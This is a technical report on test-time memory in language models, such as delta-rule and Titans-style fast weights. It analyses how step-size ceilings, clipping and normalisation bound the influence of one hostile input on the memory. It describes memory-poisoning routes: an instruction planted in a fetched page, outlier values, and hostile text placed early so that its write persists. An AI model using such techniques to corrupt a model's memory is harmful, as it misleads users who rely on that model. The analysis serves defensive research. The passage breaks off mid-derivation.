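# Step-size bounds and gradient clipping as limits on how far one input can change test-time memory

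## How text is written into a model's memory at test time

Most language models have weights that stay fixed once training ends. Some newer designs include a small group of weights, called a test-time memory, that keeps changing as the model reads. Every piece of text alters this memory, and several common engineering devices limit how far any single piece can alter it: bounds on the step size, clipping of long gradients, normalised updates, and updates that cover many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Engineers mostly introduced these devices to make training stable or fast. Whether they also help against text written to corrupt the memory depends on how the model updates it.

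A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps an entry for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A test-time memory instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed size. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the memory is itself a small model, and each update is a training step on the text that has just arrived. The underlying idea, "fast weights", goes back to the 1980s. This report follows *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) in using "test-time memory" both for small networks of this kind and for simpler matrices that store associations.

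### Fast weights, slow weights and two loops

The model's memory consists of its fast weights, which the inner loop updates on each input. The other weights, called slow weights, are set by ordinary training, or the outer loop, and do not change afterwards. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two loops by their training data. In the inner loop, each token is an example and the current sequence is the whole training set. In the outer loop, each sequence is an example and the training set is a large collection of sequences, such as a corpus of books.

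The loops also have different objectives. In the models described in *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop lowers a loss that measures how well the memory links stored pairs, while the outer loop lowers the error on the model's real task. During training, the outer gradient flows back through earlier writes, so the slow weights learn to make writes that are useful later. At inference, only the inner loop runs. The slow weights then determine what each write stores, where, and how strongly, based on what they learned from ordinary training text.

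Designs differ in which weights they update at test time. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a separate small network as the memory. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the last matrix in a pretrained model's feed-forward blocks.

In all of them, the slow weights turn each token into a few vectors. The key k is an address in the memory, the value v is what to store at that address, and the query q is used to read from the memory. A write changes the fast weights W so that the memory returns something closer to v when given k. A read passes q through the memory without changing W. Sun and colleagues write each token first and then read with the updated weights, whereas Feng and colleagues process a whole chunk of tokens with the old weights and write afterwards.

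### The delta rule

In the simplest case the memory is a matrix W and a read is the product Wq. A good memory would have Wk close to v, so take half the squared error as the loss:

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The entry of W in row i and column j affects only the i-th component of Wk, and it does so with the factor kⱼ. The derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is therefore (Wk − v)ᵢkⱼ. Collecting all the entries gives the gradient (Wk − v)kᵀ, and one step of gradient descent with step size η gives the delta rule:

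W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

The bracket holds the residual, the value to be stored minus what the memory now returns for that key. (Titans and the layers of Sun and colleagues leave out the ½, which doubles the gradient. A step size of 0.5 in their convention does the work of η = 1 here.)

As a small example of a write, suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the memory returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0). A token arrives with key k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and value v = (0, 1). The step size is 0.5.

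1. For this key the memory now returns Wk = (0.6, 0).
2. The residual is (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1).
3. The residual times kᵀ, halved, is a matrix with rows (−0.18, −0.24) and (0.3, 0.4).
4. Adding it to W gives the new rows (0.82, −0.24) and (0.3, 0.4).

Suppose a later token's query is (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns (0.3, 0.5), halfway between its old answer and the new value, because the step size is 0.5 and the key has length one. With η = 1, it would return the new value, (0, 1), and the old answer for that key would be lost.

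The write also changes older associations whose keys overlap with the new token's key, in proportion to the overlap. A query of (1, 0), which used to return (1, 0), now returns (0.82, 0.3). A query at right angles to the new key, such as (−0.8, 0.6), returns the same output as before.

The size of the write, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, is η‖v − Wk‖‖k‖, or about 0.58 here. It would have been zero if the value had been (0.6, 0), which the memory already returned, and about 5 if the value had been (0, 10). The delta rule itself sets no upper limit on this size.

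### The Titans update and "surprise"

Titans has a deeper memory, a small multi-layer network M in place of a single matrix, and a richer update. Three controls govern it: a step size η, a momentum factor μ and a forgetting rate α. The slow weights compute all three afresh for each token. In this notation Behrouz and colleagues update the memory in two lines:

Sₜ = μₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

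Their own symbols differ in a way that invites mistakes, because the letter η appears in both systems with different meanings.

| Control | Symbol here | Symbol used by Behrouz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | η | θ |
| Momentum | μ | η |
| Forgetting | α | α |

If the memory is a matrix and μ and α are both zero, the update reduces to the delta rule, apart from the factor of two. Momentum carries part of the previous change into the next step, so a token's gradient keeps changing the memory after that token has been processed. If μ stays at 0.9, the next three steps add 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the token's original change. Forgetting shrinks what the memory already holds, keeping nearly all of it when α is near 0 and almost none when α is near 1. Even at α = 1, the update still adds Sₜ, which includes any momentum carried over from earlier tokens.

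Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with the finding that people more easily remember events that violate their expectations. The gradient is large when the memory's output for a key is far from the value that arrives. (They describe it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the formula differentiates the loss with respect to the memory's weights.) *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), written for a general audience, gives two examples. If the memory already leads the model to predict an animal word, "cat" produces a small gradient. A picture of a banana peel in a serious financial report produces a very large one. The update also uses momentum, because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising steps and the memory could otherwise miss important material that comes just after the surprise.

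"Surprise" in this sense measures how badly the current memory matches a key to its value, regardless of whether a human reader would find the input new or important. A fact that the memory once held but has since lost scores high again.

Some test-time memories do not write in proportion to surprise. Feng and colleagues use the negative inner product of output and value as their loss. For a matrix memory, the gradient is then −vkᵀ, which contains no residual. The write is the same size whether or not the memory already holds the association, so a repeated sentence is written at full strength each time unless the slow weights scale it down. Cai and colleagues also use an inner-product loss. Whether these memories preferentially store unexpected input therefore depends on the loss.

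### Why this is a security problem

The update rule takes in a key, a value and a few control numbers, all of which the slow weights compute from the text and its context. It has no separate input for who wrote the text, so it treats a fetched web page, a stranger's e-mail and the user's own instruction the same way. With a squared loss, the rule writes most strongly what the memory predicts worst, which can include an instruction planted in a financial report. An attacker has indirect control over the write, by choosing the words from which the slow weights compute the vectors. The effect is also hard to remove afterwards. In the example above, four numbers hold both the old association and the new one, with no label showing which part came from which token. Every later write also starts from the altered memory, so the reliable remedy is to restore an earlier copy and run the text again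 without the offending passage.

### How long a write can last

Many designs reset the memory. The fast weights of Cai and colleagues return to their learned starting values between sequences, and Feng and colleagues reset theirs at document boundaries to stop one text from leaking into the next. A write then lasts at most until the end of its sequence, but sequences can be long. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handles contexts of more than two million tokens. When an assistant fetches a page to answer a question, the request and the page are usually in the same sequence, so the reset comes too late to stop the page from affecting the answer.

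Within a sequence, forgetting gradually shrinks a write. If α is constant, a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the write remains after n further tokens, ignoring the effect of later writes. After a thousand tokens, that is 37 per cent at α = 0.001 and practically nothing at α = 0.01. The delta rule has no such decay, so a write fades only as later tokens with overlapping keys disturb it. A single item can survive quite a lot of this disturbance. Kim and Kothari tested a public checkpoint of DeltaNet, a model whose memory follows the delta rule, on texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens with one planted item to find. The model found the item about 80 per cent of the time, before any of the extra training they were studying.

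Without a reset, only forgetting or overwriting removes what a text has written to memory. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, kept one memory running through six kinds of text in turn, including court opinions, medical papers and chat logs, with four million tokens of each. After each stage the model predicted that kind of text better, but the gain often vanished in later stages as newer material replaced it. Later text may therefore erase a harmful write too, but the result doesn't guarantee it. Zhao and Jones measured average prediction over a whole domain, and each token in their memory uses only eight of some 262,000 slots, so an individual association could remain after the average gain has vanished if later text doesn't change its slots. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, also found that attacks on chat models succeeded more often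 when updates carried over between turns than in matched sessions without updates.

### Clipping in the outer loop and in the inner loop

Gradient clipping scales any gradient longer than a chosen threshold c down to length c and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. Papers on test-time memory often mention clipping, but the term usually refers to clipping in the outer loop, which trains the model before test time. Sun and colleagues, for instance, list "Gradient clipping: 1.0" in their training recipe. That threshold applies to the gradient of the trainable parameters over a batch of half a million tokens, and it keeps one odd batch from disrupting training. There are no outer gradients to clip after training ends, so this threshold does not limit the size of the write a model makes when it reads a hostile page.

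A limit in the inner loop applies to ∇ℓ in the Titans update, or to the change that results from it, and still applies after deployment. In the delta-rule example with the value (0, 10), the gradient has length 10, so an inner threshold of c = 1 would cut the write from about 5 to 0.5, while an outer threshold of 1 would leave it unchanged.

Some published systems do limit updates in the inner loop. The released layer of *StreamTTT* (2026), a model for streaming video and language, clips the updates it accumulates over a chunk and normalises the fast weights at chunk boundaries. The paper treats both as ways to stabilise the implementation. *MemDLM* (2026), which adds an inner loop to a diffusion language model, compared several clipping thresholds on a question-answering test with long distracting text. With gradients normalised separately for each parameter, the model scored 0.684 at a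 threshold of 1.0 and 0.682 with no clipping, but only 0.630 at 0.5 and 0.640 at 2.0. This pattern looks more like noise than an effect of clipping, because the looser threshold of 2.0 did worse than both 1.0 and no clipping. The test also measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so it does not show how the memory would respond to text meant to damage it.

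## What the influence of one input means and how to measure it

A passage of text can leave its mark on a model in several places, and the marks need not agree in size. Four quantities are worth keeping apart:

1. The write size is the norm of the change that the input makes to the fast weights at the moment of writing.
2. The memory difference compares two runs over the same text, one with the input and one without it. It is the norm of the difference between their fast weights at some later point.
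3. The readout difference is what a given query gets back from one run's memory minus what it gets back from the other's.
4. The output difference compares what the two models finally produce, such as their probabilities for the next token or their answers to a question.

One run is enough to compute the write size. The other three are measures of influence proper, and they need a pair of runs.

"Without the input" also has more than one meaning. A tester can delete the tokens, replace them with harmless text of the same length, or leave them in place and set η to zero for them. Deletion shifts the position of everything that follows. It can also change the keys of neighbouring tokens, because some models blend each token with the few before it when they compute a key, as *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) does. Setting η to zero isolates the input's effect through the memory, since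 the rest of the model still sees the tokens. Replacement comes closest to measuring what matters for security, which is how much worse a hostile passage is than a harmless one in the same place.

### Write size and its three factors

The delta rule's write size follows from the form of its update, ηrkᵀ, where r is the residual. The matrix rkᵀ has the entry rᵢkⱼ in row i and column j, so its squared entries add up to

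Σᵢⱼ rᵢ²kⱼ² = (Σᵢ rᵢ²)(Σⱼ kⱼ²) = ‖r‖²‖k‖²

Taking the square root and multiplying by the step size gives

write size = η × ‖residual‖ × ‖key‖

Suppose again that W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the memory returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0). Two tokens might come next, both with that key. An ordinary token has the value (1, 1), so the residual is (0, 1), with length 1. An outlier has the value (1, 10), so the residual is (0, 10), with length 10. With η = 0.5, the write sizes are 0.5 and 5. For the same key, the memory then returns (1, 0.5) after the ordinary token and (1, 5) after the outlier.

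The usual limits act on different parts of this product.

| Kind of limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the step size | η | residual and key |
| Normalised keys | ‖key‖ | η and residual |
| Loss that discounts outliers | the residual's weight in the gradient | η and key |
| Gradient clipping in the inner loop | ‖residual‖ × ‖key‖, taken together | η |
| Normalised update | the size of the whole gradient, which it sets to a fixed value | η, and the enlargement of small gradients |
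| Normalised fast weights | the length of W, and so the Wk part of the residual | the value v |
| Updating once per chunk | none of the three factors; it changes which W enters the residual | all three |

Published designs tend to bound some factors and not others. Loo and colleagues compute η with a sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1. They fix the length of a d-dimensional key at √d and cap the length of the features entering the last layer of their memory network at 1, so a write to that layer can be no larger than the residual. But their basic design normalises only keys and queries, so a long value vector still produces a large residual.

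*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) closes more of the gap. Its rule corrects a single number, the strength with which the memory links a key k to a value v, and both vectors have length one. The part of the update that adds new content therefore has a size below 1 for any text. The part that erases can be large only because of what the memory already holds.

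The gradient of an ordinary network layer is also a product of two factors, the layer's input and the error signal coming back from the layer above. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) clips each factor separately when training on private data, which bounds the product without clipping the gradient itself.

### What later tokens do to an early write

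Let D be the difference between the two runs' fast weights just after the input in question, and let both runs then read the same tokens. One can rearrange the delta rule as

W ← W(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The last term is the same in both runs, so it cancels when one memory is subtracted from the other:

D ← D(I − ηkkᵀ)

The later values have dropped out. Only the later keys and step sizes decide what becomes of an early write.

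Each factor multiplies the part of the difference along its own token's key by 1 − η‖k‖² and leaves the part at right angles to the key unchanged. After the outlier, D has the rows (0, 0) and (5, 0). One more token with the key (1, 0) and η = 0.5 halves the difference to 2.5, and four such tokens bring it below the 0.5 that the ordinary token would have left. The difference would still be 5 after a thousand tokens with the key (0, 1), because that key is at right angles to (1, 0).

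A later token whose key partly overlaps the outlier's can spread the difference to queries that the outlier did not originally affect. If the next key is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the second row of D becomes (4.1, −1.2). The total difference shrinks from 5 to about 4.3, but the previously unaffected query (0, 1) now returns different values in the two runs.

All of this assumes that η‖k‖² is at most 2. Above 2, the update overshoots so far that the difference grows. A forgetting rate α also multiplies D by 1 − α at each step, in every direction.

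How long an input's influence lasts thus depends partly on what the outer loop learns. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) examined DeltaNet models that read the rows of a table as examples, and estimated a lower bound on how much earlier rows contribute to the final memory. Models pretrained on tables of 1,000 rows mostly kept recent rows, while variants pretrained on longer tables retained more of the early rows. A hostile row near the start would presumably also have lasted longer in those variants.

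Momentum is another reason the size of a write can differ from the memory difference it causes, because each gradient keeps contributing to later steps. In the update that *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) defines, suppose momentum is 0.9, the memory keeps 99 per cent of its content per step, and no later gradient reacts to the write. Then one token's contribution peaks 24 tokens later at about 7.8 times its first write, so logging only the first write would understate the peak effect by that factor.

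The formula for write size also leaves out erasure. Where the slow weights compute α from the token, an input can change the memory by up to α‖W‖ without storing anything. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that a short text can make Mamba models, which have a recurrent state with learned forgetting, lose earlier content.

A nonlinear memory does not have the same simple product of factors. Sun and colleagues describe two channels from an early write to the later weights. The write stays in the running sum of all updates, and it also moves the point at which the model computes later gradients. For the delta rule, the second channel produces the factor I − ηkkᵀ. For a multi-layer memory and a small difference D, the factor becomes I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H depends on the current weights and can have negative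 eigenvalues, and in those directions each step enlarges the difference. The "linear" layer of Sun and colleagues is also nonlinear, because its memory contains a normalisation step.

### From the memory to a query, and from a query to an answer

For a linear memory, the readout difference is Dq. Immediately after a delta-rule write, this equals ηr(k·q), where k·q is the overlap between the key and the query. If the query has length one, the change is at most the write size. If the key also has length one, the change is the write size times the cosine of the angle between them.

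The outlier's key has no overlap with the query (0, 1), so its write of 5 does not change what that query returns. Suppose the memory also holds a faint association that returns (0.01, 0) for this query. A small token then arrives with the key (0, 1) and the residual (0, 0.1). At η = 0.5 its write size is 0.05, a hundredth of the outlier's, and the query now returns (0.01, 0.05). The change is small in absolute terms, but many models, including the one by Hartl and colleagues, rescale what they read to a standard length before using it, so only the direction matters. The direction has turned by 79 degrees, which means the small token's write has replaced most of the answer to this query.

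The size of a change in the readout is just as weakly related to the size of the change in the output. The clearest measurements come from ordinary pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter model, perturbed the copy's weights at a magnitude of 10⁻⁵, and trained both models on identical data. When they started from a sensitive checkpoint, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases after 200 steps, and only 0.8 per cent of their generated texts were identical, although their average losses stayed nearly equal. When they started from a stable checkpoint later in the same run, the two models stayed close.

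Near-ties between tokens explain much of this. When a model is almost undecided between two tokens, a tiny change can switch which one it picks while barely changing the loss. In generated text, one such switch changes the context for every later token. The distance between weights was also a poor predictor of whether outputs would match. In one set of runs with a larger model, the relative weight difference fell from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the share of identical generations also fell, from 59 to 40 per cent.

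Liu and colleagues studied slow weights under random perturbations, so none of these percentages transfer to a test-time memory, but their method does. It involves starting two copies from the same state, changing one thing in one of them, replaying the same later data to both, and reporting the effects on weights and outputs separately. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far the two copies' later updates diverged, while the gradient norm correlated at only −0.23. However, the checkpoints come from one run in which the learning rate changed along with everything else, and the optimiser rescales gradients, so I wouldn't read this as evidence that gradient size is harmless in an inner loop.

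Measuring each token's influence with a separate run takes a lot of compute when the text is long. *DeltaTrace* (2026) needs only two runs, one original and one reference, for Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule memory with forgetting. It divides the difference between their outputs among the input tokens by tracing it back through each memory update. Each token's share depends on the reference chosen. Running the model without a suspect passage is a more direct test of that passage's influence.

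### Algorithmic stability

Statisticians have studied what happens to a learning algorithm when one training example changes. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) defines an algorithm as ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any dataset changes the expected loss on any test point by at most ε. The expectation is only over the algorithm's randomness, so the bound must hold even for worst-case data.

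Their proof follows two training runs, much as above, and tracks the distance δ between their weights. Suppose no gradient is longer than L. On the step where the runs see different examples, each moves by at most ηL, so δ grows by at most 2ηL. On every other step both apply the same update, and the question is whether that update pushes the two sets of weights apart. Let β be the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its gradient changes as the weights change. The results depend on the shape of the loss:

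- If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/β, shared steps never increase δ. Over n examples the stability bound is (2L²/n) times the sum of all step sizes.
- If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at some rate γ in every direction, shared steps shrink δ. With a constant step size of at most 1/β the bound is 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.
- If the loss is not convex, a shared step can multiply δ by 1 + ηβ. The bound then needs step sizes that fall at least as fast as 1/t, and it grows with the number of steps.

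The delta rule's loss is convex with smoothness ‖k‖², so the condition η ≤ 2/β is the same η‖k‖² ≤ 2 that kept D from growing. The argument is shorter here because each token is read once, in a known position, so D jumps once by at most 2ηL and then does not grow. In the running example, replacing the ordinary token with the outlier moves the memory by 4.5, and the bound with L = 10 is 10.

Only L is missing, because a squared loss has no largest gradient. Hardt and colleagues note that clipping supplies one.

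Most of the other assumptions also fail for a multi-layer memory. The loss is not convex, and its smoothness constant grows with the weights, so there may be no finite β to put into the formula. Even with a finite β, a worst-case factor of 1.01 per token compounds to about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. The slow weights set the step sizes, which need not decline. The division by n relies on training examples arriving in random order, which usually delays the altered example until the steps have become small, but an attacker who controls a document can put the hostile sentence first. The assumption of "the same update on every other step" also fails when memories are stacked in layers, because a changed readout in one layer alters the keys, values and step sizes in the layers above. This last problem affects linear memories as well.

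Researchers have also applied stability theory to models without test-time memory. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) bounds how much a Transformer's output changes when one earlier example in the prompt changes. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but it is multiplied by a constant for each layer, and it does not cover changes to the last token.

Song (2026) shows in *The Cost of Long Memory* that if every update to a nonlinear recurrent state shrinks every difference between two states to at most a fixed fraction ρ < 1 of its size, sensitivity to an input fades geometrically with the input's age. The delta rule alone does not meet this stronger condition, because it leaves differences at right angles to the key unchanged. Adding a forgetting rate with a fixed positive minimum would make the condition hold for a linear memory with η‖k‖² ≤ 2. Song warns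 that selective architectures, whose forgetting depends on the input, can violate this condition.

### Sensitivity in differential privacy

Differential privacy uses a closely related quantity, sensitivity, to limit what an observer can learn about one person from a computation over many people's data. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues define sensitivity as the largest change in a function's output between any two databases that differ in one entry. For example, a count of yes-answers has sensitivity 1. Adding random noise scaled to the sensitivity hides the value of any single entry.

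If the function maps a text to the final fast weights, its sensitivity is the largest possible memory difference. This is hard to determine for a trained network. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, observe that no useful, tight description of how the final weights depend on the training data is generally available, so they control the data's influence at each step instead. Their algorithm clips each example's gradient to length at most c, sums the clipped gradients, adds noise in proportion to c, and tracks the total privacy loss.

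This guarantee depends on both clipping and noise, so it does not carry over to a memory that only clips its inner-loop gradients. Clipping bounds what an example adds to one step, but not its effect on later steps, whose gradients are computed from weights the example has already changed. Private training covers this later effect by adding noise at every step, which test-time memories normally don't do.

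*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves that when noisy steps are contractive, keeping the intermediate weights secret considerably strengthens the privacy guarantee. This later result seems closer to the case of a memory, but its conditions don't hold there. A language model reads its memory at every token, so the intermediate states show up in its outputs, and the updates to a multi-layer memory aren't contractive.

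### Worst cases and averages

Both theories take a maximum over inputs because an average can miss a security failure. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a system that publishes one randomly chosen record in full. Changing one of the n records shifts the distribution of the system's output by only 1/n, so the system looks private by that average measure even though it exposes someone's record every time it runs.

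Averaging also hides outliers in write sizes. If one token in 10,000 is like the outlier and the rest are ordinary, the mean write size is 0.50045 instead of 0.5. A plot of averages over ordinary text would not reveal the outlier, but an attacker chooses tokens deliberately and could use it.

Many published stability results are averages of this kind. Hartl and colleagues prove that the expected squared norm of their memory stays bounded over a long context when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. This suits their aim of numerical stability, but it does not bound the norm for a text someone has composed. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) uses a definition of stability that compares predictions with and without one data point and allows large changes with a small probability δ. For in-context learning, *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) draws 50 pairs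 of example sets for each of 200 queries and counts how often the two output distributions stay close. Its usual threshold allows one comparison in ten to fail, which is lenient if an attacker can try ten prompts.

Worst-case bounds, by contrast, can be far too pessimistic to guide a design, because they cover every possible input to the memory, including keys and values that the slow weights could not produce from any text. An attack search gives a lower bound on the maximum influence, since the worst input found shows that influence can be at least that large. If the proven bound on the memory difference is 10 and a search finds an input that causes a difference of 4.5, the true maximum is between 4.5 and 10.

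## Ceilings on the learned step size

Of the three factors in the write size, the step size η is the easiest to limit. The slow weights compute it as a single number before the write happens, so it is enough to pass that number through a function with a maximum. In the test-time training (TTT) layers of Sun and colleagues, the step size for a token x is

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

The vector θ_lr belongs to the slow weights, so the outer loop learns it. The product θ_lr · x can be any number, and the sigmoid σ maps it to a value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and 4 to 0.98. The constant η_base is therefore a ceiling on the step size for every token. Sun and colleagues set it to 1 for their linear memory and to 0.1 for the two-layer one.

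They let the outer loop learn the learning rate because it is usually the most important setting in gradient descent, and they let it vary from token to token for extra flexibility. The gate was not meant as a defence against hostile text. In a model with 125 million parameters, it lowered perplexity by about 3 per cent, from 12.35 to 11.99. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) This was much smaller than the 1.70-point improvement from updating the memory in batches of 16 tokens instead of one batch of 2,048. These runs show that the gate helps to predict ordinary text, but none of them varied η_base, so they don't show whether 1 and 0.1 are good ceilings.

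### How large a step the delta rule tolerates

A natural place for a ceiling is the point at which writes start to make the memory worse. For the delta rule, a short calculation finds it. Let r = v − Wk be the residual before a write. The write adds ηrkᵀ to W, so for the same key the memory now returns Wk + η‖k‖²r. Subtracting this from v gives

new residual = (1 − η‖k‖²) r

If η‖k‖² is between 0 and 1, a write moves the memory's output towards v, and at 1 the output equals v. Between 1 and 2 the output overshoots v but ends up closer than it started. At 2 the error has the same size but the opposite sign. Above 2 every write increases the error, so the update is stable only if η‖k‖² stays below 2.

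If η‖k‖² is 3, which breaks this condition, each write doubles the error and flips its sign, so a token that occurs ten times in a row multiplies the error by 1,024. The repeated token also amplifies whatever an earlier hostile write left in the memory along the same key.

The limit depends on whether the loss includes the factor ½. Sun and colleagues omit it in their layers, so η‖k‖² must stay below 1. With keys of length one, a plain matrix memory would reach that limit exactly at their step-size ceiling of 1. This is only a rough guide for their linear memory, which also has a normalisation step and a skip connection.

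### The same ceiling with short and long keys

Because the condition contains ‖k‖², a ceiling on η ensures stability only if the length of the keys is also limited. With the ½ in the loss and keys of length one, a ceiling of 1 keeps η‖k‖² at half the stability limit or less. Many models instead use root-mean-square normalisation, which gives a d-dimensional key the length √d and makes the product ηd. For d = 64, a write replaces the old answer completely at η = 1/64, or about 0.016, and becomes unstable above 1/32, or about 0.031, so a ceiling of 1 is 32 times too high. Even at the sigmoid's midpoint of 0.5, one write would multiply the residual by −31.

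Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ViT³*, a study of test-time training for images, describe the underlying equivalence. For a linear memory with a squared loss, multiplying all keys and values by √η has the same effect as using the step size η. Suppose a designer lowers η from 1 to 0.01 and the slow weights respond by making keys and values ten times longer. The write becomes

0.01 × (10v − 10Wk)(10k)ᵀ = (v − Wk)kᵀ

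which is the same as before. If nothing fixes the length of the keys, the outer loop can in principle cancel a low ceiling in this way. Han and colleagues add that such a rescaling may be hard to learn and may clash with normalisation layers, so the step size still matters in practice. In the layers of Sun and colleagues, keys are linear projections of the token, which do not have a fixed length.

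ParaTTT shows both situations within one memory. Loo and colleagues give each layer of the memory its own sigmoid step size, with a ceiling of 1, while all layers share one forgetting rate. Their experiments use two layers. The cap on the features entering the last layer keeps that layer's writes within the stability condition whatever the text, as long as the features stay fixed. The same step-size ceiling allows much more movement in the first layer, which receives the full key of length √d. A write there shifts the layer's response to the same key by ηd times the error signal that comes back from the last layer. With d = 64 and η = 0.5, the shift is 32 times the error signal, compared with at most half the error signal in the last layer.

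### Which designs have a hard ceiling

LaCT, a later design presented in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), does not keep the sigmoid. It updates its memory once per chunk of 2,000 tokens or more and computes a separate step size for each token in the chunk. Titans had no official code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description. They list details that the description leaves unclear, including the number of attention heads and the handling of chunk outputs, but not the range of the step size. A training script for titans-pytorch, an unofficial implementation, sets an explicit maximum step size (ChipYTY, *titans_NPC / train_mac.py*, Hugging Face).

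| Design | Source of the step size | Hard ceiling | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer, linear memory (Sun and colleagues) | sigmoid × 1 | 1 | not fixed |
| TTT layer, two-layer memory (Sun and colleagues) | sigmoid × 0.1 | 0.1 | not fixed |
| ParaTTT (Loo and colleagues) | one sigmoid per memory layer | 1 in each layer | √d |
| DeltaNet | a number β for each token | none in the update rule; 1 if a sigmoid computes β | depends on the implementation |
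| Titans (Behrouz and colleagues) | computed from the token | none given with the update rule | 1 |
| titans-pytorch script (ChipYTY) | computed by the library | 0.1 | 8, before any learned rescaling |
| LaCT (Zhang and colleagues) | softplus | none | 1 |

DeltaNet's β plays the same role as η in the delta rule. The rule itself doesn't limit β, so any ceiling must come from the function that computes it. For Titans, Behrouz and colleagues state that the forgetting rate lies between 0 and 1 but describe the step size only as data-dependent. Their loss also lacks the factor of ½, so a matrix memory with unit keys would become unstable above a step size of 1.

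The maximum step size of 0.1 in the titans-pytorch script is the implementer's choice, and it is hard to say how much it protects the memory. The script uses 64-dimensional keys with root-mean-square normalisation, which gives them length 8 before any learned rescaling. In a plain matrix memory with a factor of ½ in the loss, η‖k‖² could then reach 6.4, more than three times the stability limit of 2. But the script's memory has two layers, and the script also normalises the gradient as in Muon, an update rule that sets the singular values of a gradient matrix to about one. The 0.1 limits the size of the finished step only if the code applies the step size after this normalisation, which would otherwise remove the step size's overall scale.

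The script also turns on momentum, whose effect a ceiling on η does not limit. If the momentum factor stays at 0.9, a gradient's total contribution over all steps is ten times its first contribution, ignoring forgetting and how later gradients change in response. With a maximum step size of 0.1, the total weight on one gradient can therefore reach 1.

LaCT has no ceiling on its step sizes, because it computes them with the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive and almost equal to z when z is large. Zhang and colleagues instead control the memory by normalising the fast weights after every update and, in their strongest version, applying Muon to the gradient of the whole chunk. They point out that the step sizes then express only the relative importance of the tokens within a chunk.

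A ceiling would still be useful there, because each token's share of the update depends on how large its step size is relative to the others. Suppose a chunk contains one token with a step size of 20 and 2,047 ordinary tokens with a step size of 0.01 each, the initial value in Zhang and colleagues' image experiments. If all the tokens' gradients have the same length, that one token has about as much weight as all the others together. With a ceiling of 1, its share would be below 5 per cent. The formula allows a step size of 20, though real text might not produce one in a trained LaCT model.

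### One token can replace an association

Even where a ceiling keeps the memory stable, it may do nothing for a particular stored fact. With a key of length one, the answer after a write is

(1 − η) × old answer + η × v

At η = 1, an update erases the memory's old answer for a key. A sigmoid keeps η below 1, but an input of 6 gives 0.9975, which leaves 0.25% of the old answer. A single token can therefore overwrite almost everything the memory stored under its key without violating the stability condition.

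A memory needs to be able to replace stored information. If a document first says that a meeting is on Tuesday and later corrects this to Thursday, the model should return Thursday. But the update rule applies to a forged correction the same way it applies to a real one.

A lower ceiling preserves more of the old answer. At η = 0.1, one write leaves 90 per cent of it, though seven consecutive writes with the same key leave less than half. A long new value can still outweigh what remains. Suppose the memory returns (1, 0) for a key and η is 0.1. Writing the value (0, 1) to that key changes the answer to (0.9, 0.1), which is still mostly the old one. Writing (0, 100) instead changes it to (0.9, 10), turning its direction by about 85 degrees. If the model then rescales readouts to a standard length, almost nothing of the old association remains. Protecting the association therefore requires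 a limit on the length of the value v as well as a low ceiling on η.

### Whether a learned gate is a defence

If the slow weights can set a step size for every token, they might set a tiny one for harmful text, which would limit its effect more than the ceiling alone does. Sun and colleagues note that η(x) can be read as a gate on the gradient, and a good gate would stay closed for anything not worth remembering.

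What the gate learns follows from how the outer loop trains it. Let L be the model's later prediction error, W′ the fast weights after the write and ∇ℓ the inner-loop gradient, so that W′ = W − η∇ℓ. The effect of a slightly larger step size on the later error is

∂L/∂η = −⟨∇L(W′), ∇ℓ⟩

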